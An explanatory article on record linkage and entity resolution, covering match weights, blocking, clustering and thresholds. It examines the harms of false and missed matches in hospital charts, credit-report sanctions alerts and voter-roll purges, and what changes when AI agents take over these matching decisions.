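# Delegating Record Matching and Data Cleaning to AI Agents: Lessons from Entity Resolution Research

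## How records are matched, and which decisions an AI agent takes over

Entity resolution, which statisticians usually call record linkage, means deciding which records refer to the same person, organisation or thing. One child may appear in the files of a hospital, a school and a tax office, with the name spelled differently in each, an old address in one and no identity number in another. Anyone who wants to count children, or to follow one child's health over several years, first has to work out which records belong together. Halbert Dunn gave an early definition of the task in 1946, describing each life as a book and linkage as putting its pages together (Binette and Steorts, 2022, *(Almost) all of entity resolution*). Census offices now use entity resolution to remove duplicate records, and human rights researchers have used it on four overlapping lists of deaths in the Syrian war.

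Matching records is rarely a problem where every office uses the same personal number, as in the Scandinavian countries. Many countries have no such number. In the United Kingdom, the tax authority uses the National Insurance number and English health services use the National Health Service (NHS) number, but education data do not reliably include either (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017, *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*). Linkage then has to rely on names, birth dates, sex and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

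Suppose a health agency asks an AI agent to link two public health registers of one million records each. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools and acts on data with little supervision. The registers cover the same people, and in the simplest case every person has exactly one record in each. The agent must then find one million true pairs among a trillion possible ones.

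### Two kinds of error

For any pair of records the agent can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Harron (2022), in *Data linkage in medical research*, lays them out as doctors lay out the results of a diagnostic test:

| | Records of the same person | Records of different people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the pair | True match | False match |
| Agent does not accept the pair | Missed match | True non-match |

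A false match treats two people as one, while a missed match leaves one person's records unconnected. Precision is the share of accepted matches that are true, and recall is the share of true matches that the agent accepts. If the two registers contain 1,000,000 true matches and the agent accepts 950,000 pairs, of which 940,000 are right, it has made 10,000 false matches and missed 60,000 true ones. Its precision is 98.9% and its recall is 94%.

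Medical readers may also expect to see specificity, which here would be the share of non-matching pairs that the agent correctly leaves unlinked. Specificity is nearly useless for this purpose because almost all of the trillion pairs are obvious non-matches, so it is still 99.999999% when the agent makes 10,000 false matches. Harron recommends precision and recall for this reason.

Most matching software scores each pair of records and accepts the pairs above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. In Harron's illustration, a threshold of 15 keeps false matches below 1% of the links but misses 40% of the true matches. Lowering it to −5 cuts the missed share to 10% but raises the false match rate to 30%. Each threshold gives a particular pair of error rates, called an operating point, and the best one depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

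### From blocking to merging

A pair of records reaches its final state in four steps, and each step has errors of its own.

Comparing every record in one register with every record in the other would take a trillion comparisons, so the work begins with blocking, which selects the pairs worth comparing, usually those that agree on a chosen field (the blocking key), and skips the rest. If the agent blocks on postcode and a woman moved to a new postcode between her two registrations, her records are never compared, even if her name and birth date match. Harron, Dibben and colleagues warn of the same problem with blocking on region. Month of birth doesn't change, but blocking on it cuts the number of comparisons only about twelvefold. Linkage teams often run several passes with different keys, so that one pass can catch matches that another misses.

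No later step can recover a pair that blocking has dropped. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching pipeline that their team at Walmart tested on six public datasets, the largest with 5 million records. On a music dataset, a single search index missed 67 true pairs. Combining several indexes with different settings recovered 11 of them. Lowering the match threshold would have recovered none, because those pairs never reached the matcher.

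The surviving pairs are then compared. The oldest method is a fixed rule, such as "link if birth date, sex and NHS number agree". English hospital admission records were long linked with a three-step rule of this sort, which *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) checked on 417,259 admissions of children and young adults. The rule's most common failure, with 3,642 cases, occurred when the NHS number was missing and the hospital's own patient number differed, but sex, birth date and postcode all agreed. No step in the rule allowed this combination, so the records stayed unlinked, although a person looking at them would probably have linked them.

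Comparing records produces pairs, and clustering turns the pairs into groups that each stand for one entity. The usual method chains the pairs, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster. Pavani and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a restaurant called Sakura Sushi. One record gives a Portland address and phone number, another gives a Seattle address and phone number, and a third has only the name. The third record conflicts with neither, so the matcher links it to both, and chaining then puts the Portland and Seattle records in the same cluster although nobody compared them.

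Pavani and colleagues measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score between 0 and 1. On the 5-million-record dataset, a cautious method that attached each record only to its best neighbour scored 0.667, while chaining scored 0.002. But on a set of bibliographic records, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by reconnecting records that the cautious method had left scattered. The team concludes that chaining is safe when the matcher's precision is above 0.9, but in its own test on place names, chaining cut F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 even though precision was 0.994. The check that the team built is probably safer. It compares up to three representative records from each cluster before joining two clusters, and keeps them separate if any comparison fails. With this check, F1 stayed at 0.667 on the largest dataset and reached 0.972 on the place names.

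In the two registers, each cluster should hold two records. But real registers contain duplicates, and any duplicate or nearly empty record can cause a chain to form.

The last step, merging, is optional. A link marks two records as the same person's and keeps both, while a merge combines them into one representative record. Merging can go wrong even when the cluster is right. If the merged record keeps the older of two addresses, the agency's letters go to the wrong house, and the next linkage that relies on postcode misses this person. If the cluster is wrong, the merged record contains two people's medical histories under one name, and the mistake affects everyone who later uses the data.

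### Adding up the evidence

Fixed rules work poorly when records disagree in many small ways, because each combination of differences needs its own rule. The standard alternative scores the evidence for a match field by field. *A Theory for Record Linkage*, a 1969 paper by the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, set out this method, and much linkage software is still based on it.

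The model uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks mistype. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. It is about one half for sex and about one twelfth for month of birth. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's match weight. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A field that is missing from either record adds nothing.

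Hagger-Johnson and colleagues published the m and u values they used for English hospital records. Applying the two formulas to these values gives the weights in the table.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of birth | 0.95 | 0.03226 | +4.88 | −4.27 |
| Month of birth | 0.94 | 0.08333 | +3.50 | −3.93 |
| Year of birth | 0.91 | 0.05 | +4.19 | −3.40 |
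| Sex | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | +16.05 | −1.64 |
| NHS number | 0.90 | 0.00001 | +16.46 | −3.32 |
| Hospital's own patient number | 0.62 | 0.00002 | +14.92 | −1.40 |

Agreement on sex adds very little to a pair's match score, since half of all strangers agree on it, but agreement on postcode adds a great deal because strangers almost never share one. Disagreement on postcode lowers the score by only 1.64, because about a third of true pairs have different postcodes.

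The weights can be added because the model treats the fields as independent. Their probabilities therefore multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

To set the cutoffs, Fellegi and Sunter first rank every possible pattern of agreement by its ratio of m to u, from highest to lowest. The linker accepts patterns from the top of the list until the rate of false matches reaches its tolerable limit, and rejects patterns from the bottom until the rate of missed matches reaches its own. The patterns left in the middle form the review zone, the range of scores that goes to a person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two chosen error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. This mattered to them because each undecided pair required expensive manual work.

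In practice, people often set the cut-offs by judgement. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues used a single cut-off with no review zone. They looked at a histogram of the weights, tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30, read through the kinds of pairs each would accept, and settled on 21.5. The choice visibly affected the error rates in the older data. For admissions from 1998 to 2003, their main setting gave 3.6% false matches and 2.4% missed matches, while the strict cut-off of 30 gave 2.5% false matches and 6.8% missed matches.

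### The person who moved, and the twins

Suppose two records, one from each register, agree on birth date, sex and postcode, but the NHS number and the hospital's own number are missing. The pair's weight is 4.88 + 3.50 + 4.19 + 0.85 + 16.05, or about 29.5. This is well above the cut-off of 21.5, so the agent accepts the pair.

If the same person has moved house, the postcodes differ. The weight is 4.88 + 3.50 + 4.19 + 0.85 − 1.64, or about 11.8. This is below the cut-off, so the match is missed.

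Lowering the cut-off to include people who have moved would let in too many false matches, because the registers are so large. If every record lacked both numbers and the hospital values held, about 234,000 of the million true pairs would agree on birth date and sex but differ on postcode. About 67 million pairs of strangers would show the same pattern, because so many of the trillion possible pairs share a birth date and sex by chance. The lower cut-off would therefore add nearly 290 false matches for every true one. A match weight measures how strongly the evidence points towards a match, but does not account for how rare matches are among all the pairs.

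Twins produce the opposite error, a false match. Twin sisters who live with their parents have the same birth date, sex and postcode. If the identity numbers are missing, comparing one sister's record with the other's gives a score of 29.5, the same as comparing two records of one girl. The agent therefore accepts the false match with as much confidence as a true one.

Independence is the assumption that fails. Fellegi and Sunter state it in two parts. When two records belong to the same person, an error in one field must not make an error in another more likely. When they belong to different people, a chance agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely. Twins who live together violate the second part because they share both a birth date and a postcode. Under independence, records of two different people would agree on birth date, sex and postcode about once in 1.5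 billion pairs, or some 670 times across the two registers. If 10,000 of the million people were same-sex twins living together, they alone could add up to 10,000 more matching pairs.

Fellegi and Sunter knew that real fields are not quite independent, but they expected the method to work well anyway, as long as the files contained enough identifying information to link the records. That is a fair defence for most pairs, but it does not cover twins with no identity numbers, because the files do not contain enough information to tell them apart.

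Twins' records can still be matched to each other even when their NHS numbers are present and differ. The difference lowers the weight by 3.32, to 26.1. If the hospital's own patient numbers differ as well, the weight drops to 24.7, which is still above 21.5. The penalty is small because m for the NHS number is only 0.90, meaning one true pair in ten disagrees on it, and adding up weights applies the same penalty to twins as to everyone else. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues added rules to deal with this when they built the reference data they used to judge the hospital algorithm. In that data, records with different NHS numbers could match only if the total weight passed 35 and nothing indicated a multiple birth.

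Pavani and colleagues, working in a commercial setting, used a similar remedy. Their pipeline includes vetoes, which set the match probability to zero when both records have a given identifier and the values clearly differ. On a restaurant dataset, the vetoes raised cluster purity, roughly the share of records grouped with others of the same entity, from 53.1% to 84.4%. In a health register, a veto on the NHS number would keep twins' records apart, but it would also split the records of any patient whose number someone once mistyped.

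Fields can also lack independence because their values tend to be missing from the same records. *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* describes an attempt to link infection records with children's intensive care admissions. Records without an NHS number also tended to lack a surname, so pairs that failed to agree on one usually failed to agree on the other, and the sum of the weights counted the same gap twice. The weights were still changing after three rounds of estimation.

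The score also depends on how missing values are treated. For a pair that agrees on birth date, sex and postcode but lacks both numbers, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues give a weight of 26.14, against the 29.5 calculated above. The gap of 3.32 equals the penalty for a disagreeing NHS number, so they seem to have scored a missing NHS number as a disagreement. Li, Xu and Grannis (2022), in *The Data-Adaptive Fellegi-Sunter Model for Probabilistic Record Linkage*, call this a common strategy. It lowers the score for the person who moved house from 11.8 to 8.4. An agent that changed this setting without adjusting the threshold would change which people it matched.

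### What passes to the agent

In nearly all of the methods so far, people design a fixed sequence of steps, and the software runs it once, deciding whether each pair matches using only what the two records contain. In *Agentic ER*, Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this with agents that decide what to do next. They define agentic entity resolution as resolving collections of records through agents that repeatedly plan actions, carry them out, observe the results and update their beliefs until the decisions are stable.

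In the case of the person who moved house, the agent would find a pair with a weight of 11.8 and plan to look for an earlier address. It would act by querying the register's address history, and observe that the old postcode in one record matches the current postcode in the other. It would then update its estimate of whether the records belong to the same person, and either accept the pair or repeat the loop. A one-pass matcher would have rejected the pair at 11.8.

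Each action in the proposal consists of a tool and its settings, such as the match threshold. The tools include blocking methods, matching models, searches of outside sources, questions to people, and ways of combining conflicting signals. An agent could use a simple rule for easy pairs and a language model for ambiguous ones, with a different threshold for each, while weighing accuracy against cost and delay.

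*Agentic ER* is a vision paper that contains a definition, a design and a list of open problems, but no experiments. Papadakis and colleagues say that suitable benchmarks do not exist and that no system yet treats the whole pipeline as a set of actions to plan over. They also expect errors from early steps to compound in ways that are hard to trace.

The systems that researchers have tested hand less over to AI. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) grades data agents from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, fully autonomous. At level 2, an agent carries out steps in a pipeline that people designed, and at level 3 it designs the pipeline under human supervision. The agentic proposal aims for at least level 3, while the Walmart pipeline looks more like level 2. In the Walmart pipeline, a language model drafts the matching rules and a domain expert revises them over three to five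 rounds. The model also labels example pairs, and the expert reviews its low-confidence labels. An AI agent and a conventional search program together tune about 40 settings.

Cost explains part of this division of labour. Pavani and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million pairs at about $450 with a language model and $12 with the small matcher that learns from its labels. Showing a language model every possible pair from the two registers would cost $450 million. If blocking kept 20 candidates for each record in one register, the language model would cost about $9,000 and the small matcher $240. An agent matching the two registers would therefore spend most of its effort choosing and configuring tools, and would read only a small share of the pairs itself.

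If the proposal works as described, the agent takes over five decisions from people. One is the choice of blocking key, which determines which records get compared. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which data engineers chose keys by hand, such as the first or longest word of a name. An agent would choose the keys and could change them partway through, which would also change whose records are never compared.

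The choice of threshold also passes from people to software. The hospital researchers chose theirs by reading through examples. The automated pipeline in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* picks the threshold that gives the best F1 on pairs labelled by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. F1 fixes a balance between false and missed matches, so the pipeline adopts that balance without anyone having asked how much harm each kind of error does. If an agent sets a new threshold with each action, the linkage may have no single operating point to report.

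An agent may also decide what evidence to use. A conventional matcher uses the fields it receives, while an agent may search the web or other databases for more. This is delicate for health registers. Harron, Dibben and colleagues describe a common safeguard under which the people who link records see only names, dates and other identifiers, and the people who analyse them see only the medical content. An agent that consulted diagnoses to settle a doubtful pair might well match more accurately, but it would breach this separation.

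The agent would also decide when to ask a person. Fellegi and Sunter's two cut-offs fix the review zone in advance, so anyone can work out which pairs a human will see. Under the agentic proposal, the agent asks a person when it judges that its uncertainty is high enough to justify the expense. The twins would probably never reach a reviewer, because a pair that scores 29.5 does not look uncertain.

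Finally, the agent decides when to stop. Papadakis and colleagues note that stopping too early produces wrong matches and stopping too late wastes money. They add that if a fixed budget runs out partway through, the agent has to answer with incomplete evidence.

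## Finding out what false matches and missed matches cost, and whom

An agent can't make these five decisions well until someone tells it how much harm each kind of error would do. The registers don't contain that information, because the harm depends on what people do with the linked records.

The agent that accepted 950,000 pairs got 10,000 of them wrong and missed 60,000 true matches. If the agency only wants to know how many people the two registers cover, it subtracts the 950,000 links from the two million records and gets 1,050,000, which is 5% too high. If a looser threshold adds 50,000 more false matches and no true ones, the count drops to exactly 1,000,000, the correct number. This setting is better for a headcount because the two kinds of error cancel out, but it is much worse if doctors read the linked records. With each record linked only once, 60,000 patients would now have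 part of someone else's medical history in their charts.

A list of harms has to start with how the matches will be used. For each use, the agency writes down what someone will do when two records match and what they will do when the records don't match. It can then ask how each error would affect the person concerned, who else it would harm, how soon anyone would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage. In a hospital, a match adds information to a patient's chart. In a benefits office it may stop a payment, and in an election office it may remove a voter from the roll.

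### One patient with two charts

When a hospital misses a match, one patient ends up with two record numbers and two charts. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* reports that these duplicate records make up about 5% to 10% of hospital electronic records, and that up to 92% of them come from human error at registration. It also cites an average extra cost of $1,950 per inpatient stay.

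When a patient has two charts, a doctor may open one and miss the allergy noted in the other. *Errors Related to Information Technology (IT)* (2012), part of the annual report of SHOT, the United Kingdom's national scheme for reporting transfusion errors, traced seven reports to computer records that staff had failed to link, merge or reconcile. But most duplicates seem to do no visible harm. At a children's hospital in Dallas, duplicate records affected care in 4% of confirmed cases, according to a former records director quoted in Physicians Practice (2024). Those duplicates delayed emergency treatment and operations and led staff to order the same tests twice.

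*Double trouble*, a study by Gavriel Roda of the University of Colorado and colleagues that BMJ Group published in February 2026, compared 1,698 patients who had duplicate charts with 4,388 similar patients who had a single chart. All were adults admitted to 12 hospitals in one US health system between July 2022 and June 2023. About 11% of the patients with duplicates died in hospital, against 2.5% of the others. The patients with duplicates also needed intensive care more often (46% against 19%) and stayed longer (101 hours on average against 74).

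According to the publisher's summary, patients with duplicate records are five times more likely to die. That slightly overstates the gap, because the figure is a ratio of odds (deaths divided by survivors), which HealthDay (2026) gives as 4.7. The ratio of the two death rates is 4.4.

The more serious problem is that the study doesn't show that duplicate charts cause deaths. Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman without identity papers. The clerk can't find her old chart and opens a new one under a temporary name. She now has a duplicate chart, and she is also far more likely to die than someone admitted for a planned knee operation. Her illness led to the duplicate, and it would have put her life at risk even if the clerk had found her old chart.

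Roda and colleagues tried to address such differences with propensity score matching, which balances the recorded characteristics of the two groups. The method can't balance characteristics missing from the data, and the researchers could not account for how many diagnoses each patient had or how often each had used health care. Both omissions matter because people with many illnesses register more often, and every registration is another chance for a clerk to create a duplicate.

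To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 30% of unidentified emergency patients and 2% of other patients die, and that duplicate charts don't affect either rate. If unidentified emergency patients made up 32% of the duplicate group and 2% of the comparison group, about 11% of the duplicate group and 2.6% of the comparison group would die. A share of 32% is probably too high, but a smaller imbalance could still explain much of the gap.

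Two of the study's other results are at least consistent with this explanation. Patients with duplicate records were only slightly more likely to have an emergency intervention (6% against 5%) or to be readmitted within 30 days (12% against 11%). If missing information caused most of the extra deaths, one might expect more of these patients to have needed emergency intervention first.

Missing information very likely does harm some patients, and Roda and colleagues suggest plausible ways, such as unseen allergies and time lost searching two charts. But an agency shouldn't use their death rates to estimate the harm from a missed match. If duplicates caused the whole difference in death rates, they would account for 8.5 extra deaths per 100 inpatients with duplicates, and the true number is probably much lower. It would be lower still in the two public health registers, since most people in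 them are not in hospital.

Merging duplicate records has its own risks. CRICO's *Issue 28 Patient Safety Alerts* describes a hospital that could not merge a patient's two active records until after discharge, because the merge would have voided all active orders. *Duplicate Medical Records in the Inpatient Setting, Perceptions and Experiences* reports a similar problem at the University of Colorado Hospital, where consolidating charts can lose active orders that someone must then re-enter by hand. An agent that correctly identified a duplicate and merged the charts immediately could cancel a patient's medication orders.

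### Two patients in one chart

Hospital records staff call a chart that holds two patients' information an overlay. Most overlays begin at registration, when a clerk picks the wrong existing patient and adds a new visit to that chart. Proffitt explains in *Overlays* that some begin when staff who are clearing up duplicates merge the records of two different people. An agent told to remove duplicates could make the same mistake many times. If the agency judged the agent by how many duplicates it removed, every overlay it created would improve its score.

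*New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another* (Green and Adelman, 2016) describes a typical case. A 55-year-old man visited a new doctor to have his cholesterol checked. The practice already had a patient with the same first and last name and the same age, but a different birthday. A new receptionist found that patient's chart and checked the visitor in under it. The test showed slightly raised cholesterol, and the doctor sent the result and some diet advice through the online portal to the wrong man. Nobody noticed the error until he rang the practice, surprised to get a result for a blood test he had not had.

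Each such mix-up involves two patients, as a BMJ blog points out. One receives something meant for the other, who goes without. In the cholesterol case, the harm was a delay and a loss of privacy, but it can be far worse. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a hospital team that let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened the wrong record and were following someone else's "do not resuscitate" order. The charts in that case were separate, but after a wrong merge, every team that opened the combined chart would see such an order.

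It is hard to say how often overlays cause harm. Of 1,752 patient identification errors that reviewers assessed for harm, two (about 0.1%) led to a death and 149 (about 8.5%) needed some intervention, according to HealthExec's *Patient ID errors happen*. But those errors include every kind of mix-up, and most mix-ups have nothing to do with record matching. Green and Adelman cite a New York hospital's review of more than 1,500 orders entered for the wrong patient, in which only 3.2% involved patients with similar-sounding names. In another study they cite, more than 80% of such orders were attributed to staff switching between patients while being interrupted.

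There is no good estimate of the harm per overlay, and the estimates for duplicates are also poor, so comparing the two takes judgement. An overlay is arguably worse. A doctor who sees nothing about allergies can ask the patient, but may not ask after seeing "no known allergies" copied from a stranger's record. Patients or their families sometimes catch the mistake, but they can't if the patient is unconscious and no family is present. *Registration mistakes can harm patients clinically* describes a child whose chart had become mixed up with that of his uncle, who had the same name. A nurse asked about a condition in the record before surgery, and the boy's mother insisted he didn't have it.

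### A sanctions alert based on a name

A false match can also harm people who have no dealings with whoever designed the matching. The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a product that TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting companies, introduced in 2002. The US Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom it is generally illegal to do business. For businesses that wanted the service, TransUnion compared only each customer's first and last name with the names on the list, and put an alert on the customer's credit report if they matched.

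In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and that Nissan would not sell to him. His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy that left out the terrorist-list alert and mentioned the alert in a separate letter. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

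TransUnion had already lost a similar case. Justice Thomas, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court, recounted how the company had flagged Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, as a match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $100,000. Afterwards TransUnion required names to match exactly and changed "match" to "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

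Incentives explain this better than the usual trade-off between the two errors. Comparing birth dates where both records had them would have removed many false matches and probably added few missed ones. But TransUnion charged more for reports with the alert, and dealers had reason to fear a missed match because selling a car to someone on the list risked breaking the law. The harm of a false match fell mainly on the buyer, who had not chosen the product or the rule.

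Lawsuits can move only some of that cost back to the company. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters, and the jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held that only 1,853 of them could sue over the matching, because theirs were the only reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files but, in the majority's view, had suffered no concrete harm. The majority compared the alert to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Under this ruling, a company owes no federal damages for a false match until it passes the match on and someone is harmed.

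### Cancelling voter registrations

American states have to clear old registrations from their voter rolls because people move and register again elsewhere. The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a consortium of states, compared members' rolls and returned pairs of registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million records and flagged more than a million. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) used the program's data to examine what would happen if officials acted on such matches.

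A large file can contain many pairs of different people who share a name and birth date, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Among n people with the same name who were born in the same year, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and roughly one pair in 365 shares a birthday. That gives about one coincidental pair among 28 such people and about 107 among 280.

Names and birthdays cluster, which adds more false matches. Women named June tend to have birthdays in June, and first names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name are often close in age. Clerks also enter the first of the month when they don't know the day. Goel and colleagues found that an implausible 14% of the 2012 vote records had such a date and left those records out of their main analysis. In the remaining 104 million records, 763,133 pairs shared a name and birth date. They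 estimated that 97% of these pairs were two different people who had each voted once.

The same rule would work far better on the two health registers. If names and birth dates coincided as often as in that voter file, the trillion possible pairs would include only about 140 pairs of strangers with the same name and birth date, against up to a million true matches. The number of strangers matched could be higher if some names are especially common locally. McCoy, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Matching identifiers in electronic health records*, found that the most common name at one American health organisation appeared on 2,552 records. If those were all different people, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, about 110 pairs would share a birth date. Nearly all the matches would still be right, because almost everyone in one register is also in the other. A search for double voters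 finds mostly coincidences because almost nobody votes twice.

Iowa gave Goel and colleagues a list of 100,140 pairs of voter registrations that Crosscheck had flagged before the 2012 election. For 34,900 of the pairs, both states had the last four digits of the registrant's Social Security number. Comparing those digits shows fairly reliably whether two registrations belong to one person.

| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Digits agree (same person) | Digits differ (two people) |
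|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the other one | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

The match on name and birth date was right about 74% of the time when used to find people who were registered twice. The same rule on the same fields was right in 7 cases out of 1,483, or about 0.5%, when used to find people who had voted twice.

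Indiana told its registrars to cancel a registration if it was older than one in another state with the same name and birth date. But the older registration is sometimes still in use. Someone may move away, register elsewhere, then come back and vote under the original registration, and states also differ in what they record as the registration date. In Iowa's data, 2,542 people with two registrations had voted only under the older one. Cancelling the older registrations would have put those votes at risk to prevent seven double votes, or more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

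All of those 2,542 matches were correct. The harm comes when the official then deletes the registration that the voter still uses. False matches add to this harm. For 65% of Iowa's pairs, at least one state lacked the digits, so an official could not have told which column of the table a pair belonged in. Applying the rule to both columns would also have put at risk the votes of the 1,678 people in the second column who voted under the older registration, and of one voter in each of the 1,476 pairs where two different people voted. In total, 5,696 legitimate votes would have been at risk, or about 800 for each double vote prevented.

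This ratio is uncertain because its denominator is only seven and the pairs with known digits are not a random sample. Goel and colleagues point out that double voting could be five to ten times as common as in this sample without changing the conclusion. At ten times, the rule would still put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote, counting only correct matches. Some of these voters might notice in time and register again. Preventing double votes is not the only reason to keep voter rolls accurate, but leaving an unused, outdated registration in place until a more careful check does little damage.

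### Who chooses and who pays

In each case, the organization that set the rule had reasons to care more about one error than the other. TransUnion sold alerts. Indiana's rule let registrars shorten the roll, while voters removed by mistake would have had to correct the error themselves. A hospital pays for some missed matches through repeated tests and rejected insurance claims, but the patient bears the medical risk.

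In statistical work, keeping linkers and analysts apart to protect privacy can also hide the linkage choices from the analysts, who must rely on the data, as Harron and colleagues point out. The linkers may never learn that a threshold biased someone's results.

Complaints don't correct this imbalance, because people complain only about errors they can see. A claimant whose payment stops will call the office that week, but a patient whose old allergy record never reached the new chart won't complain, because neither the patient nor the doctor knows it is missing. An agency that adjusted its agent's threshold in response to complaints would therefore be responding almost entirely to the visible errors.

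The agency that runs the two health registers would do better to fill in a table like the one below before the agent starts, with help from patients, claimants and others whom errors would harm. The entries for treatment and roll removal draw on the cases above, while those for benefits and statistics come mostly from reasoning about how such offices work. The four uses clearly need different cost ratios (the harm of one false match divided by the harm of one missed match), so one threshold can't suit them all.

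| Use and error | Harm | Who bears it | How soon it shows | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: false match | Staff act on another patient's history or orders | Both patients | At once if a patient notices, otherwise perhaps only after an injury | The chart, with difficulty; the treatment, often not |
| Treatment: missed match | Staff don't see an allergy or diagnosis, or repeat tests | The patient; the hospital or insurer pays for repeated tests | Often never | Staff can join the charts later, but can't reverse the effects of poor care |
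| Benefit payment: false match | A claimant loses money, or the office counts someone else's income against them | The claimant | Within weeks, when a payment stops | The office can repay the money, but not always the debts that built up meanwhile |
| Benefit payment: missed match | The office pays one person twice | Taxpayers | At an audit, if at all | Partly, if the office can recover the money |
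| Removal from a roll: false match | An eligible voter loses their registration | The voter | Often on election day | The voter can register again, but a missed vote is lost |
| Removal from a roll: missed match | An old registration stays on the roll and, very rarely, allows a double vote | The election office and other voters | At the next check of the roll | The office can still remove the registration, but usually not a vote already cast |
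| Statistics: false match | The count of people is too low, and some histories mix two people | Whoever relies on the figures, including people whom a policy affects | Rarely, unless someone checks the linkage | Yes, if the agency keeps the original records and links them again |
| Statistics: missed match | The count is too high, and some histories break off early | The same people | Rarely, unless someone checks the linkage | Yes, in the same way |

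## Setting the match threshold from those costs

Once the agency has settled on a cost ratio for one use of the linked data, the threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose two records belong to the same person with probability p. If the agent accepts the pair, the expected harm is (1 − p) times the harm of a false match. If it leaves the pair unlinked, the expected harm is p times the harm of a missed match. Accepting is the better choice when

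(1 − p) × harm of a false match < p × harm of a missed match

Equivalently, the agent should accept a pair when the odds that it is a match, p/(1 − p), exceed the cost ratio. If a false match is ten times as bad as a missed one, the odds must exceed 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, the agent should accept any pair that is more likely than not to be a match.

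The harm of an error here means the extra harm compared with getting that pair right. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give an example from screening for lead poisoning, using costs that two medical researchers published in 1991. Missing a poisoned child cost $6,159, but finding and treating one cost $4,361, so the mistake cost $1,798. A false alarm cost $168, against $63 for a correct all-clear, so that mistake cost $105. The cost ratio is 105 divided by 1,798, or about 0.06. In the registers, the harm of a missed match is likewise only the lost benefit of the correct link. If a patient's other record contains only an old address, missing it does almost no harm.

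### From match weights to odds

To turn a match weight into odds, the agent has to account for how rare matches are. It multiplies the prior odds (the odds of a match before it has looked at any field) by 2 to the power of the weight. For the two registers, the prior odds are about one to a million, so a weight of 19.9 brings the odds to about even. A cost ratio of 10 requires another 3.3 points, for a cut-off of about 23.3, and a cost ratio of 100 puts the cut-off at about 26.6.

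The pair of records for the person who moved house scored 11.8, which gives odds of roughly 1 to 285 that they match. The agent should accept that pair only if a missed match is at least 285 times as bad as a false match.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the cost ratio that would justify a given cut-off. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 on their hospital records before settling on 21.5. On the two registers, those cut-offs would imply the following cost ratios.

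| Cut-off | Odds of a match at the cut-off | Implied view of the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 977 | A missed match is about 1,000 times worse |
| 20 | About even | They are equally bad |
| 21.5 | 3 to 1 | A false match is about 3 times worse |
| 30 | 1,074 to 1 | A false match is about 1,000 times worse |

Ten points of weight multiply the odds by 1,024, so three round numbers on a histogram cover a millionfold range of opinion about harm.

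As far as anyone can tell, the hospital researchers did not hold these opinions. The prior of one in a million is an assumption about the two registers. The researchers scored only records that fixed rules had left unlinked, for which the prior would have been different. They stated no cost ratio, and chose 21.5 because it accepted the kinds of pairs they thought were right, such as those with a missing postcode but the same sex, birth date and hospital number. Kaivanto and Steel point out that the values implicit in a threshold are those that would justify it, which may differ from the values that led someone to choose it. If the agency's agent copied 21.5, the agency would be committing itself to the 3 to 1 ratio.

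Many linkage teams in effect use a cost ratio of 1. According to *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* (Harron, Wade and colleagues, 2014), people typically look down a list of pairs sorted by weight and put the threshold where a pair seems more likely than not to be a match. That threshold is right if the two errors are equally harmful, but the method doesn't take into account whether the links will feed a headcount or a hospital chart.

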